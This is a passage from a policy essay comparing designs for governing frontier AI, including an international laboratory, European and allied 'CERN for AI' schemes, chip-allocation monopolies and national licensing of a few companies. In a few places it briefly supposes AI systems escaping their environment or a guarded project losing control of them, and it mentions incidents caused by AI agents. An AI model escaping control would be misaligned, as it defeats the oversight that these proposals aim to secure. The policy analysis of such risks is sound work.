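The plan's international laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), belongs to Phase 1. One reader described the core idea as a Manhattan Project for AI with more attention to international stability and a ban on competitors. GUARD differs from MAGIC mainly in timing. MAGIC's moratorium and laboratory would start together, and the laboratory is part of what countries get for accepting the moratorium. Under *A Narrow Path*, countries would first adopt a moratorium for their own reasons and build the shared laboratory afterwards. If Phase 1 never followed, each country would have to enforce a long prohibition separately.

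That ordering makes the plan depend heavily on the national rules, and early readers thought some of them too broad or too weak. The ban on AI improving AI applies to what the plan calls "found systems", meaning systems produced by mathematical optimisation instead of human-written code. Miotti and colleagues replied to one critic that this covers a small part of all AI activity. The critic answered that it would still cover almost every useful system, including ChatGPT. Another reader thought the main weakness was that watching large data centres does little to stop algorithms improving, and that MAGIC shares this weakness.

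The reader who compared GUARD to the Manhattan Project also proposed that it sell shares and access to its models to raise money, win over industry and speed up its work. That might help with funding, but it would bring back the commercial pressure that a single developer is supposed to remove.

### The Chinese state as a test case

Phase 0 assumes that each country will have a competent regulator, independent of political decisions, with power to stop training runs, revoke licences and break up companies. A participant in a policy hackathon co-hosted by ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, looked for weaknesses in those assumptions as they would apply to China. Nobody has tried to enforce such a treaty, so the participant argued from cases in other industries.

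The weakest assumption is that the regulator would be independent. Chinese regulators answer to the Party and to ministries, and political priorities can override their judgement, as happened when China tried to regulate its power sector independently in the early 2000s. Enforcement tends to come in campaigns. An AI regulator under pressure might begin by overlooking some underreporting and end up helping to conceal a project.

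Local officials also have a reason to shield companies from the rules, because they gain from investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by underreporting emissions and disabling monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provinces would now want to protect data centres and AI companies too. Companies may also evade the rules themselves, for example by training several models that each stay below the threshold and then combining them.

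Finally, China's interest in the treaty could weaken. It has a reason to cooperate while it depends on foreign chips, but once it can make enough of its own, it would lose less by leaving. The United States, as the leader, has little reason to sign a treaty that lets its rival catch up.

The proposed fixes draw on China's civil nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects plants alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. None of these bodies is independent in the sense that *A Narrow Path* requires, but by most accounts the arrangement works, so a treaty could call for competence and verifiable results instead. It could also offer China good positions in GUARD, access to chips and exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests.

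An international laboratory would avoid some of these difficulties. If no Chinese company may work in the top tier, a Chinese regulator never has to judge whether a company's model is safe enough, which is the decision most exposed to political pressure. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody was secretly training models in China or the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel expected a monopoly to make that job simpler, and it probably would, but the inspectors would still need access. The great powers' interests could also still shift, which is why the Baruch Plan failed.

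### Miotti's turn to prohibition

Miotti's recent writing for the general public argues for a ban on superintelligence and does not argue for a laboratory. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, Miotti (2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution", arguing that no technical method is in sight for controlling AI much more capable than people. He wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then organise an international agreement that other countries would help verify. Members would use sanctions, export controls and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it. No country or body would be exempt. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* presents the same view. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*,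 Miotti (2026) urged governments not to wait for another warning shot.

ControlAI's campaign material has moved the same way. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes national regulators that would license training runs above a set size, the data centres that supply the computing, and applications built on licensed models. The scheme is not exclusive, because any developer that met the conditions could apply. Superintelligence would be illegal for all of them, and the brief does not mention an international laboratory. *Designing the DIP*, which explains the group's lobbying plan, requires a plan to strengthen democratic institutions "instead of concentrating power". Giving a single laboratory the sole right to build the most powerful AI fits that requirement badly.

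Miotti's campaign has changed, perhaps more than his beliefs have. The lobbying plan applies the principles of *A Narrow Path*, GUARD's parent document, and he does not reject MAGIC in these texts. He may also find a ban easier to explain to lawmakers than a treaty organisation. The ban and the consortium were already separate in autumn 2023, when Miotti published a draft treaty whose prohibition covered military and civilian systems and made no exemption for MAGIC.

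Some readers of the treaty objected to the consortium because, if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, a carefully guarded international project could lose control of them as easily as a company could. The MAGIC plan offers a possible answer in its stopping rule, which bars the consortium from building more capable systems until it has a proof. Critics can still doubt that an organisation with thousands of staff and a mission to build advanced AI would obey a rule that could keep it idle for decades. The plan does not require an outside body to enforce that rule.

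### Too few laboratories?

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. This matters because nobody knows which approach to safety will work. If the leaders of a single laboratory choose the wrong one, there is no competitor to show the mistake. Compartments make this worse because they stop researchers from hearing about one another's failures.

The disadvantage of this arrangement depends partly on how much safety research requires systems above the threshold for exclusive development. MAGIC would allow outside researchers to use smaller models to study interpretability and mathematical proofs of a system's limits, and some versions would lend them computing power remotely from a "compute bank", whose operators would monitor its use. Outside researchers could not directly study dangers that appear only in the most capable systems, and those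 dangers are the reason for having the consortium.

A single organisation can pursue several methods at once if its funders let it. The Manhattan Project enriched uranium in more than one way and worked on two types of bomb. When its scientists found in 1944 that plutonium would not work in the simpler design, they could turn to the other. In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly because critics such as Edward Teller thought Los Alamos needed competition. The government kept its monopoly over American bomb design, but each laboratory now had rivals able to find fault with its work. This arrangement is a better precedent for the consortium than secrecy is, although weapons designers could settle many of their disagreements with test explosions, and no equivalent test can show that an AI system will never escape control.

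The other main objection is that a single laboratory is a single point of failure. If thieves steal its models or its leaders misuse them, no other organisation of similar ability exists to respond. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lists the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and power grabs from inside among the dangers. It also recommends that the project's board set limits in advance on how much authority AI systems may have over its research. However, a single site is easier to guard than several.

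A small calculation shows how the two objections pull against each other. Suppose that each laboratory has a probability p of losing a dangerous model in a given year, and that the laboratories' fortunes are independent. The probability that at least one of n laboratories loses one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With an invented p of 5%, the risk is 5% for one laboratory and about 40% for ten, because one failure is enough. The same formula shows a benefit of having more laboratories when one success is enough. If each laboratory has a 10% chance a year of discovering a reliable way to control powerful systems, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 10% with one laboratory and about 65% with ten.

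The numbers are made up, and real laboratories would not be independent. A single consortium would have the whole budget, so it would be more likely to make a discovery than any one of ten laboratories. It would also be the most attractive target for spies, but it could be eight times as likely to be robbed as each of the ten without raising the overall chance of theft. Supporters of a monopoly therefore have a decent case on security but a weaker one on research, particularly for MAGIC, whose permission to continue depends on a discovery that nobody has made.

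Besides the risk of theft, a major power could leave the treaty, which could bring down both the laboratory and the moratorium, or a government could seize the site. The nuclear panel proposed spreading plants out to guard against seizure. MAGIC would instead put everything in one place and rely on the host's neutrality, but Singapore could not hold off a great power that tried to take the site. One later design would concentrate most frontier computing in a few monitored facilities and let both the international body and individual states halt work there. That protects against a rogue laboratory, but a government might shut down a facility for reasons unrelated to safety.

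Another weakness of *Taking control* and Miotti's draft treaty is that the body that does the research also sets the threshold. Separating these functions would help. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, allows very high-risk AI only in a joint international laboratory, but gives political decisions to a council, scientific advice to a commission, monitoring to an agency and disputes to an adjudicator. The convention also sets a higher limit, of the kind described earlier, that applies even to the laboratory.

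As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They note that much of the work can be done remotely, so there is little need to move every researcher to one site, but they accept that the network would be harder to secure and control. It would restore much of the variety lost with a single developer, and one laboratory could check another's proof before anyone relied on it. The laboratories would have to share enough for the checking to work, so a spy in any of them could learn about the others' work. They would also need a rule, which the proposal does not provide, for cases where one laboratory says a system is safe and another disagrees.

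## CERN for AI: exclusive and competing designs

Supporters of joint public work on AI often call for a "CERN for AI". The label fits MAGIC, with its ban on everyone else's top-tier work. It also covers plans with nearly the opposite effect, in which a shared laboratory would compete with the companies already building the most capable AI.

### One label, several schemes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at a summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the same city. The idea became popular without a fixed meaning, and GCSP lists the laboratory's purpose, structure and membership as open questions. It might train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic research, including on safety. It might be a single site, a network or a joint fund.

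The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". Some would create a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, and others an international institute to test models for safety. Still others aim to secure computing power for Europe or to build frontier models jointly.

A scheme for a shared laboratory is exclusive if it also restricts everyone else. The laboratory's purpose is not enough to tell, since two projects could train the same models and treat outsiders quite differently. If there is a restriction, the laboratory is a licence holder, and its safety rules govern all the work of that kind that anyone may legally do. Otherwise its rules bind only its own staff, and a company that finds them too strict can carry on as before.

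Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has discussed a CERN for AI devoted to safety research, which would not exclude other developers. Its scientists would need privileged access to companies' models, so they would depend on the firms whose work they were trying to make safer. ICAIN, a network launched by Switzerland, is equally open. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025) describes it as a decentralised way to pool computing power, data and talent.

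Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, comes much closer to an exclusive scheme. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he proposes merging the frontier projects of many countries and companies into one highly secure civilian project. He notes that designs differ on whether such a project would run alongside existing ones. That choice matters more than the merger itself, because if companies could stay out, or their former employees could start a rival, the merged project would just be a very large competitor.

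### Europe's version

The label has had most political success in Europe, where Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, which Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They estimate that the institution would need €30–35 billion in its first three years. The EU, member countries and private partners would pay most of this, and the institution would also earn money by licensing technology and renting out computers.

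The institution's programme directors would fund outside researchers, as the American defence agency ARPA did, while in-house teams would do the work that needed tighter security or closer collaboration. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Their representatives would have the final say, advised by two independent expert boards, one on the institution's mission and the other on scaling up and releasing its systems. The legal basis would be Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to set up joint undertakings for research.

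The institution would study how to make AI reliable and interpretable, and would also build AI systems. Petropoulos and colleagues want it to eventually be able to work on the world's most advanced AI, even if it does not start there. Other developers would face no new limits.

The budget looks small beside what those developers spend. Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025, more than twice the European institution's three-year budget. The EU's existing "AI factories", which provide computing for start-ups and researchers, are smaller still. Each can spend at most €400 million on computing, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, while OpenAI was building clusters of more than 100,000.

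Petropoulos and colleagues reply that money matters less than it used to. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders with relatively few resources, partly by using better methods to train its models after the main training run. This is fair evidence that a newcomer can get near the frontier, but weaker evidence that it can stay there, because richer laboratories can copy published methods and run them on more chips.

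European researchers also disagree about what counts as a "CERN for AI". *The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint on the news site Science Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, which has its own treaty, stable long-term funding and independence from industry and the Commission. The think tank's design also falls short by that standard, since it uses EU law and private money. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens call for one pan-European centre and warn against diluting the idea in another viewpoint, summarised in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). These researchers disagree with the Commission about how Europe should compete, and neither side proposes making other developers stop.

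### A partnership without the superpowers

Hoos also co-wrote *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a plan with a wider membership. It concerns "AI bridge powers", countries with substantial talent and computing power but too little to sustain a frontier programme alone. The paper argues that without a joint programme, these countries must either depend on American or Chinese systems or fall behind. A foreign supplier could copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off. Washington's restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that this worry was reasonable.

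By the plan's own figures, the partnership would start far behind the United States, which had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the EU. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, the United States had about 1,079,000 in October 2025 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000, a ratio of nearly fourteen to one. Abecassis and colleagues expect five European "gigafactories" to have at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would be a great improvement, but most would come from American companies, so Washington could prevent the partnership from getting them.

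Abecassis and colleagues also project costs by extending past trends:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The first row starts from an estimate for xAI's Grok 4 and multiplies it by 2.4 each year. The second starts from the hardware for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable. The table leaves out researchers' pay and the many experiments behind each finished model. But it may also overstate what a good model needs, since Anthropic's modest training totals for 2026 suggest a well-run newcomer could get near the frontier for less than the most expensive run costs.

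Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as either working outside the United States and China or coming from elsewhere. This is a generous measure of the available talent, because it includes people who moved to California years ago and may want to stay. The paper's authors hope to "call home" a large share of them with good salaries, shared computing and a more responsible way of working.

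The partnership would have a few core sites, and its members would share costs and licensing rights. Its proponents argue that it would not need to dominate the frontier, because having a fairly capable model of their own would protect members from coercion and strengthen their position in negotiations. It might also encourage good practice elsewhere by competing for researchers who care about safety.

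The plan's effect on safety is uncertain. Another serious competitor might raise standards, or it might make the leaders hurry. The plan would also complicate an exclusive scheme. If governments later agreed to close the top tier, they would have to license the partnership, absorb it or shut it down, and its members would have spent tens of billions on the assumption that they could stay in that tier. On the other hand, states with their own laboratory would have something to trade for a place in a joint one. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the plan, later urged the Security Council to license frontier AI. The two positions are compatible if newcomers can obtain a licence, but hard to reconcile if only the existing leaders can.

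### Belfield's allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies, which would begin as a new competitor and could become something close to a legal monopoly. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks CERN is a poor model for it. He argues that CERN can include rival states because particle physics has few military uses, whereas a joint AI project with China would invite theft of the models. He prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who shared the costs and received limited access, though he admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

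The partnership would grow in five phases, starting with an agreement on a pilot project among the United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Because companies would already have ordered the current generation of chips, the partners would promise to buy the next generation. The US government would find land, permits and energy for the site and keep it secure.

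The partners would then build the cluster and train a frontier model, to show that they could and to set an example of careful testing. People in member countries could use the model remotely. Alternatively, the partnership could send copies to licensed organisations, which would adapt the model and offer it to users in their own countries. Belfield likens this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it.

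If the pilot went well, the partners would buy the next generation of chips and train a larger model, then decide on each later step separately, every year or two. CERN grew in a similar way, one accelerator at a time. This way, governments would not have to make an enormous commitment at the outset, and they could end a disappointing project early.

In the fourth phase, private and national projects would join the partnership until it did most, and perhaps all, of the largest training runs. Belfield says this would not involve banning private developers. Instead, chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership, for a set period. Once the partnership had moved on to newer chips, it could pass the old ones to licensed organisations in member states. A company outside the partnership could still train smaller models or build on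 its models.

In the last phase, the partnership would reach agreements with adversaries, especially China. They would not become members, but inspectors could check the site and the partners could share some safety test results, as the United States and Russia have done with information about nuclear weapons.

### Exclusion by chip supply

Chip allocation under Belfield's fourth phase would be harsher than licensing in one respect, because outsiders would have no test to pass. A company refused a licence can ask which condition it failed and apply again. A company without the newest chips would have broken no rule, and a perfect safety record would not give it priority.

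This design also leaves outsiders more room to train models than a prohibition would. Companies would keep the chips they already had and could use more of them to make up for their age. If a new chip trained three times as fast as an old one, an outsider would need three times as many old chips to match a run in the same time. That would cost a lot in hardware and electricity, but it would be legal.

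Better algorithms would help outsiders even more. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that algorithms become six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an outsider using older chips could match the partnership's model after two years with one thirty-sixth of the computation. So keeping the newest chips to itself for that long would give the partnership a lead of perhaps two years, and dangerous capabilities would still reach everyone else. Regulators can lower a legal threshold as algorithms improve, but the partnership could hardly recall chips that other companies had bought.

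Chipmakers would also have to cooperate. They could agree to sell only to the partnership if it paid enough, or governments could order them to. Belfield notes that the Defense Production Act, the main law the US government might use on AI companies, makes firms fill government orders before others. A similar rule could give the partnership first access to new chips without any law against training. Lawmakers might find it easier to pass than an exclusive licence, and the public might not notice that it had a similar effect.

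Belfield concedes that this would be a major intervention in the market. It would cut frontier AI development "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", with less variety and more bureaucracy, and he asks for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. His main defence is that rising costs are already concentrating the work. Frontier training runs cost $10–100 million in 2024, and he expected them to cost $10–100 billion within a decade, with the clusters costing about ten times as much. But he says his proposals would be much less compelling if scaling failed or algorithms improved significantly. Algorithms have improved a great deal since, so the cost argument is weaker than it was when he made it.

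Belfield ranks an allied partnership, a purely national project and private companies on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility, where private companies come first. The national project comes first on security. The rankings are his own judgements, and he presents them as a contribution to a debate. He doesn't rank a moratorium, so the rankings can't be used to compare one with the partnership.

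The advantages depend partly on whether allies can restrain Washington. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting the others, whose real power would be the threat to leave. That threat would be strong from the Netherlands and Taiwan, which are home to companies essential to chip production. For an ally without such a company, leaving would become much harder in the fourth phase, when the newest chips would go only to the partnership and a country that left would lose access to them.

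China would remain outside the scheme, short of chips but under no agreed limit. The scheme could therefore create a monopoly among American allies while China continued its own programme. Belfield thinks the allies' lead would let them take their time over safety. That is plausible while the lead is large, but they would feel pressure to rush again if it shrank.

### What Hassabis has asked for

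Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of an international equivalent of CERN for the final steps toward AGI. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world agreed to one. He answered "I think so," according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He said he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached, and that the CERN equivalent would need the whole world to take part.

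Taken seriously, that is an exclusive scheme, because doing the final steps in one place means nobody can do them anywhere else. This is why the question began with everyone pausing. Hassabis was answering a hypothetical, though, and did not offer a plan for reaching that point.

Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that Hassabis instead proposed that summer a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release and, if necessary, slow the industry. It would be modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers, and any developer that followed its rules could still compete. In August, Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported that he was using his move away from the daily running of Google DeepMind to press for independent oversight, and had discussed the idea with the heads of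 other laboratories. He may still hope for a joint laboratory later, but he has put his effort into the standards body.

### Laboratory or inspectorate first

Some campaigners for international rules think the idea of a CERN for AI is a distraction. They believe that catastrophe could be only months or years away and that the world lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. They argue that a new public laboratory would probably be two or three generations behind the leading companies, so its good conduct would not change theirs, and that a centre for safety research would have no power over them. They think merging the leading companies under a pause would help, but they see no prospect of it because the companies' chiefs are rivals and even smaller firms would resist being absorbed.

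The critics would therefore begin with red lines, meaning limits that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check them. The idea has some support. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for international oversight. The critics add that agreements usually come before the institutions that apply them, citing the EU's AI Act, the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear regime.

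By contrast, governments founded the IAEA in 1957, eleven years before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which then relied on the agency's inspectors. Governments can evidently start with either an agency or a treaty, and an agency with modest powers may make it easier to agree on strict limits later.

A better reply to the critics is that a laboratory and an inspectorate can strengthen each other. Future of Life Institute (2024) summarises a project in which one facility would do all frontier training and an international agency would supervise the sharing of its models. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on computing could accumulate large numbers of chips. As in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, the monopoly would simplify inspection, and countries that gave up their own frontier projects would get access to the joint one.

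This reply works for a laboratory that replaces the others, but it does little to support the European institution or the bridge powers' partnership, either of which would add another site for inspectors to visit. Their supporters can argue more modestly that inspectors need reliable ways to tell whether a system is safe, and that a public laboratory could help develop them. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't justify waiting for the results before setting limits.

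The critics are mostly right about timing, even for exclusive designs. Governments can set a limit and inspect for violations without a shared laboratory, but a laboratory cannot be exclusive until somebody enforces a limit on everyone else. However, states may refuse to accept the limit unless they trust that the laboratory will follow and that they will have a share in it. The Baruch Plan never overcame this problem. Belfield's proposal avoids asking states to accept a limit first. Countries would join to get the chips and the models, and the restriction would come later through chip orders, when countries that disliked it would have little choice.

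## A few licensed companies

Governments could license a few private companies to develop the most capable AI. Nobody would have to build a laboratory from scratch, and the work would keep some of the variety that would be lost with a single international developer. The licence holders would be separate businesses with their own owners and customers, unlike the coordinated laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested as a fallback for MAGIC. No country has tried this with AI, so most of the evidence about how to design it comes from other industries.

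### How many licences

A law can limit the number of licensed companies directly, with a cap, or indirectly, with conditions that few developers can meet. Under a cap of three, the regulator turns away a fourth applicant even if it is the safest of the four. Without a cap, the regulator licenses every developer that meets the conditions, so the number stays small only if the conditions are difficult or expensive to meet.

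Under the invented figures used to compare one laboratory with ten, the chance that at least one licence holder loses a dangerous model in a given year is 14% with three holders and 26% with six. The chance that at least one finds a reliable way to control powerful systems is 27% with three and 47% with six. But the world gains from a discovery only if the company shares it, while a lost model can harm everyone. A scheme with several holders therefore needs a rule that makes competitors share their safety findings.

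In 1983 the British government promised that for seven years it would license only two national fixed-line telephone networks, British Telecom and a newcomer, Mercury, to give Mercury time to establish itself. Mercury never came close to BT's size, and the government ended the duopoly in 1991. The cap kept other companies out but produced little competition between the two. One advantage was that it came with a review date, which gave ministers an occasion to drop it.

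### Choosing the holders

The easiest choice is to license the companies already working above the line, since they have the staff and equipment and nobody has to shut them down. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took this approach with countries, recognising only the five that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. India, which tested a device in 1974, has never joined. A similar cutoff for AI would reward the companies that had moved fastest, and announcing it in advance would give others a reason to start a large training run before the date.

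It would also select companies for their size rather than their safety. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* attributes the summer's dangerous incidents to AI agents from leading companies, which such a scheme would license automatically.

Regulators could instead invite applications and choose the best on safety, price or both. They could also help newcomers, as Britain did when it auctioned five licences for third-generation mobile networks in 2000. Four operators already served the market, and the government reserved the licence with the most spectrum for a new one. The winner built the Three network, which competed with the older operators for two decades before it merged with Vodafone in 2025. An auction alone would favour the richest AI company, but a regulator could first reject every bidder that failed a safety test.

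An international scheme might let states nominate the licence holders. Governments would have more reason to accept a closed top tier if one of their own developers could work in it, and the partnership of "bridge powers" that Abecassis and colleagues proposed would be an obvious nominee. But governments tend to back their national champions, whatever the companies' safety records, and refusing a nominee would become a diplomatic dispute. A panel that the nominating states did not control would therefore have to judge the nominees.

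### Whether a qualified newcomer must get in

American law keeps civil nuclear power open to new companies. The Atomic Energy Act requires the regulator to issue commercial reactor licences "on a nonexclusive basis" to applicants that meet its safety standards and other conditions. There are few reactor operators because reactors are expensive and the standards are demanding.

American airline licensing used a looser test until 1978. A new airline had to satisfy the safety authorities and also convince the Civil Aeronautics Board that the public needed its service. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to enter the scheduled domestic market and approved none. After Congress deregulated the industry, new airlines still had to pass the safety checks but no longer had to prove they were needed. An AI law that let the regulator consider whether the country needs another frontier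 developer would risk the same result. Limiting the conditions to safety and security would remove the easiest excuse for refusing a newcomer.

Newcomers may struggle to pass even a fair test, because the best evidence that a company can handle a top-tier model is that it has already handled one, and the law forbids outsiders to gain that experience. One solution is to license the work in stages. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, notes that a government could issue a single licence before development begins and attach conditions to every later step, or could issue several licences. With several, the regulator could let a newcomer do one supervised training run slightly above the licensing threshold before deciding whether to allow a larger one.

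A right to enter is also worth little if applicants cannot find out the conditions. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that the administration's voluntary testing programme had become a licensing regime in practice, pointing to that month's restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had told the government which partners were receiving GPT-5.6. Ball complained that nobody, including the officials deciding, knew what would earn a developer permission for a general release.

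Ball expected the government to refuse every request until a safety standard existed. That was too pessimistic, since the government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic within weeks. But the problem of secret conditions remained. According to a later Center for American Progress article, the administration reportedly finished a framework for "covered frontier models" in early August and declined to publish it.

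### Open-weight models and developers below the line

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them. This conflicts with exclusive licensing, because if a licence holder published a top-tier model, people without a licence could run it and remove its safeguards, and no regulator could recall the copies. An exclusive scheme would almost certainly have to ban the release of top-tier weights, even by a developer whose training run was safe.

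A separate licence for distribution would make this explicit. Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a regime in which the US government would license AI hardware and the creation and dissemination of frontier systems. A developer could then be allowed to train a model but not to publish it. In the United States, restrictions on publication would also face a constitutional challenge, because courts presume that the government may not block speech in advance, though they have not settled whether model weights count as speech.

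The US government has already tried controlling exports of model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. A company therefore needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them for anyone to download. The government has since withdrawn the rule. The exemption protected researchers and small companies that rely on open models, but a scheme meant to contain dangerous systems could not include the same exemption.

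The effect on today's open-weight developers depends on where the compute threshold for a licence is set. At 10²⁴ FLOP, only a licence holder could develop models like DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. At 10²⁵, anyone could, and better algorithms would make each new generation of models below the threshold more capable. Open-weight developers would therefore gain most from a high, fixed threshold, but that would also do the least to contain capable AI.

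A developer just below the licensing threshold has an incentive to stay there, perhaps by splitting its work among several models. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, once their yearly spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount. A company could not avoid such a rule by splitting its work among models, but a small company with unusually efficient methods might never spend enough to be covered.

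Exemptions for small companies also work differently under an exclusive scheme. Some American AI legislation applies only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to another Lawfare article, startups doubt that this spares them, but it is at least meant to reduce their paperwork. Under an exclusive scheme, exempting a small company from the licence would let it do dangerous work with no oversight, so the company would have to qualify for a licence or keep its AI below the capability level that requires one.

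### ControlAI's three licences, from application to decision

ControlAI's plan for national regulators, which has versions for Britain, the United States and other countries, is one of the clearest outlines of a licensing system, though it has not been put into practice. The example of a hypothetical company that wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and sell it to hospitals shows how the parts of the system would work together.

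The company first adds up the computation it plans to use. The total exceeds ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company needs a training licence. It sends the regulator detailed plans for reducing the risks, matching the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024. These include procedures for shutting the system down if the dangers prove unacceptable.

The company would also have to train at a licensed data centre or cloud provider. Completing the run in 90 days takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and data centres and cloud providers with capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second need a compute licence. The operator must track its hardware and check who its customers are, much as banks do. This gives the regulator a way to notice a company that starts training without permission.

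The compute threshold is low. A hundred chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second reach it, but they would need more than three years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. Many data centres that could not train a top-tier model in a reasonable time would therefore need licences. The low threshold may be deliberate, since a company could try to spread one run across several sites, but the regulator would spend much of its time on organisations that pose little danger.

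The regulator then examines the application. An AI Safety Board sets the thresholds and decides which capabilities matter, with advice from a scientific group. It must refuse certain systems regardless of the plans, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, any that can escape their environment, and any without a safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough). These bans also apply to systems below the thresholds.

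Another ban, on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, could by itself determine whether any company gets a license. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. A strict regulator could refuse every likely applicant for this reason, and a lenient one would have to decide how much help from AI to allow.

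If the company gets its licence, it trains the model under supervision, and the board can order a shutdown at any time. Selling the model to hospitals requires an application licence. ControlAI's American version would require applicants to declare the purpose and sector, so that a company could not get approval for one narrow use and then sell the model for everything. Approval is automatic if the product closely resembles one that already has a licence and adds no significant capability. The hospital product would still need any approval medical law requires. A developer that broke the bans could lose its licences, be made to delete its systems and face prosecution.

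ControlAI's proposal includes no limit on the number of licences, no deadline for decisions and no right of appeal, and it does not guarantee a licence to applicants with adequate plans. A government could therefore implement it as an open system or a closed one. The proposal also does not require licence holders to sell access to their models. A startup that builds medical software on a licensed model could lose access if the model's developer launched a rival product.

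OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, without the power to block them. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. That is reasonable for an advisory test, but in a top-tier licence the same default would let a dangerous run begin because an agency was short of staff. A missed deadline could instead entitle the applicant to a quick court ruling, with the run on hold until then.

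### The proposals of 2026

The proposal Yoshua Bengio made at the Security Council in September amounts to a licensing scheme. He said developers should show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, and he compared frontier AI to medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He did not say how many developers should hold licences. If the scheme followed those industries, any developer that qualified could get a licence, so only a few would hold one if few could qualify. The scheme would also ban some systems, because he wants nobody to develop AI that could cause large-scale harm.

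Bengio also wants compulsory liability insurance, which could keep out more developers than he intends. Insurers don't have a long record of AI accidents to base prices on. The nuclear industry faced a similar problem in the 1950s, and in 1957 Congress limited reactor operators' liability and promised public money beyond what private insurers would cover. Without similar support, perhaps only the richest AI companies could afford a policy. Getting countries to agree is harder still. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls at the meeting, while China called for shared global governance.

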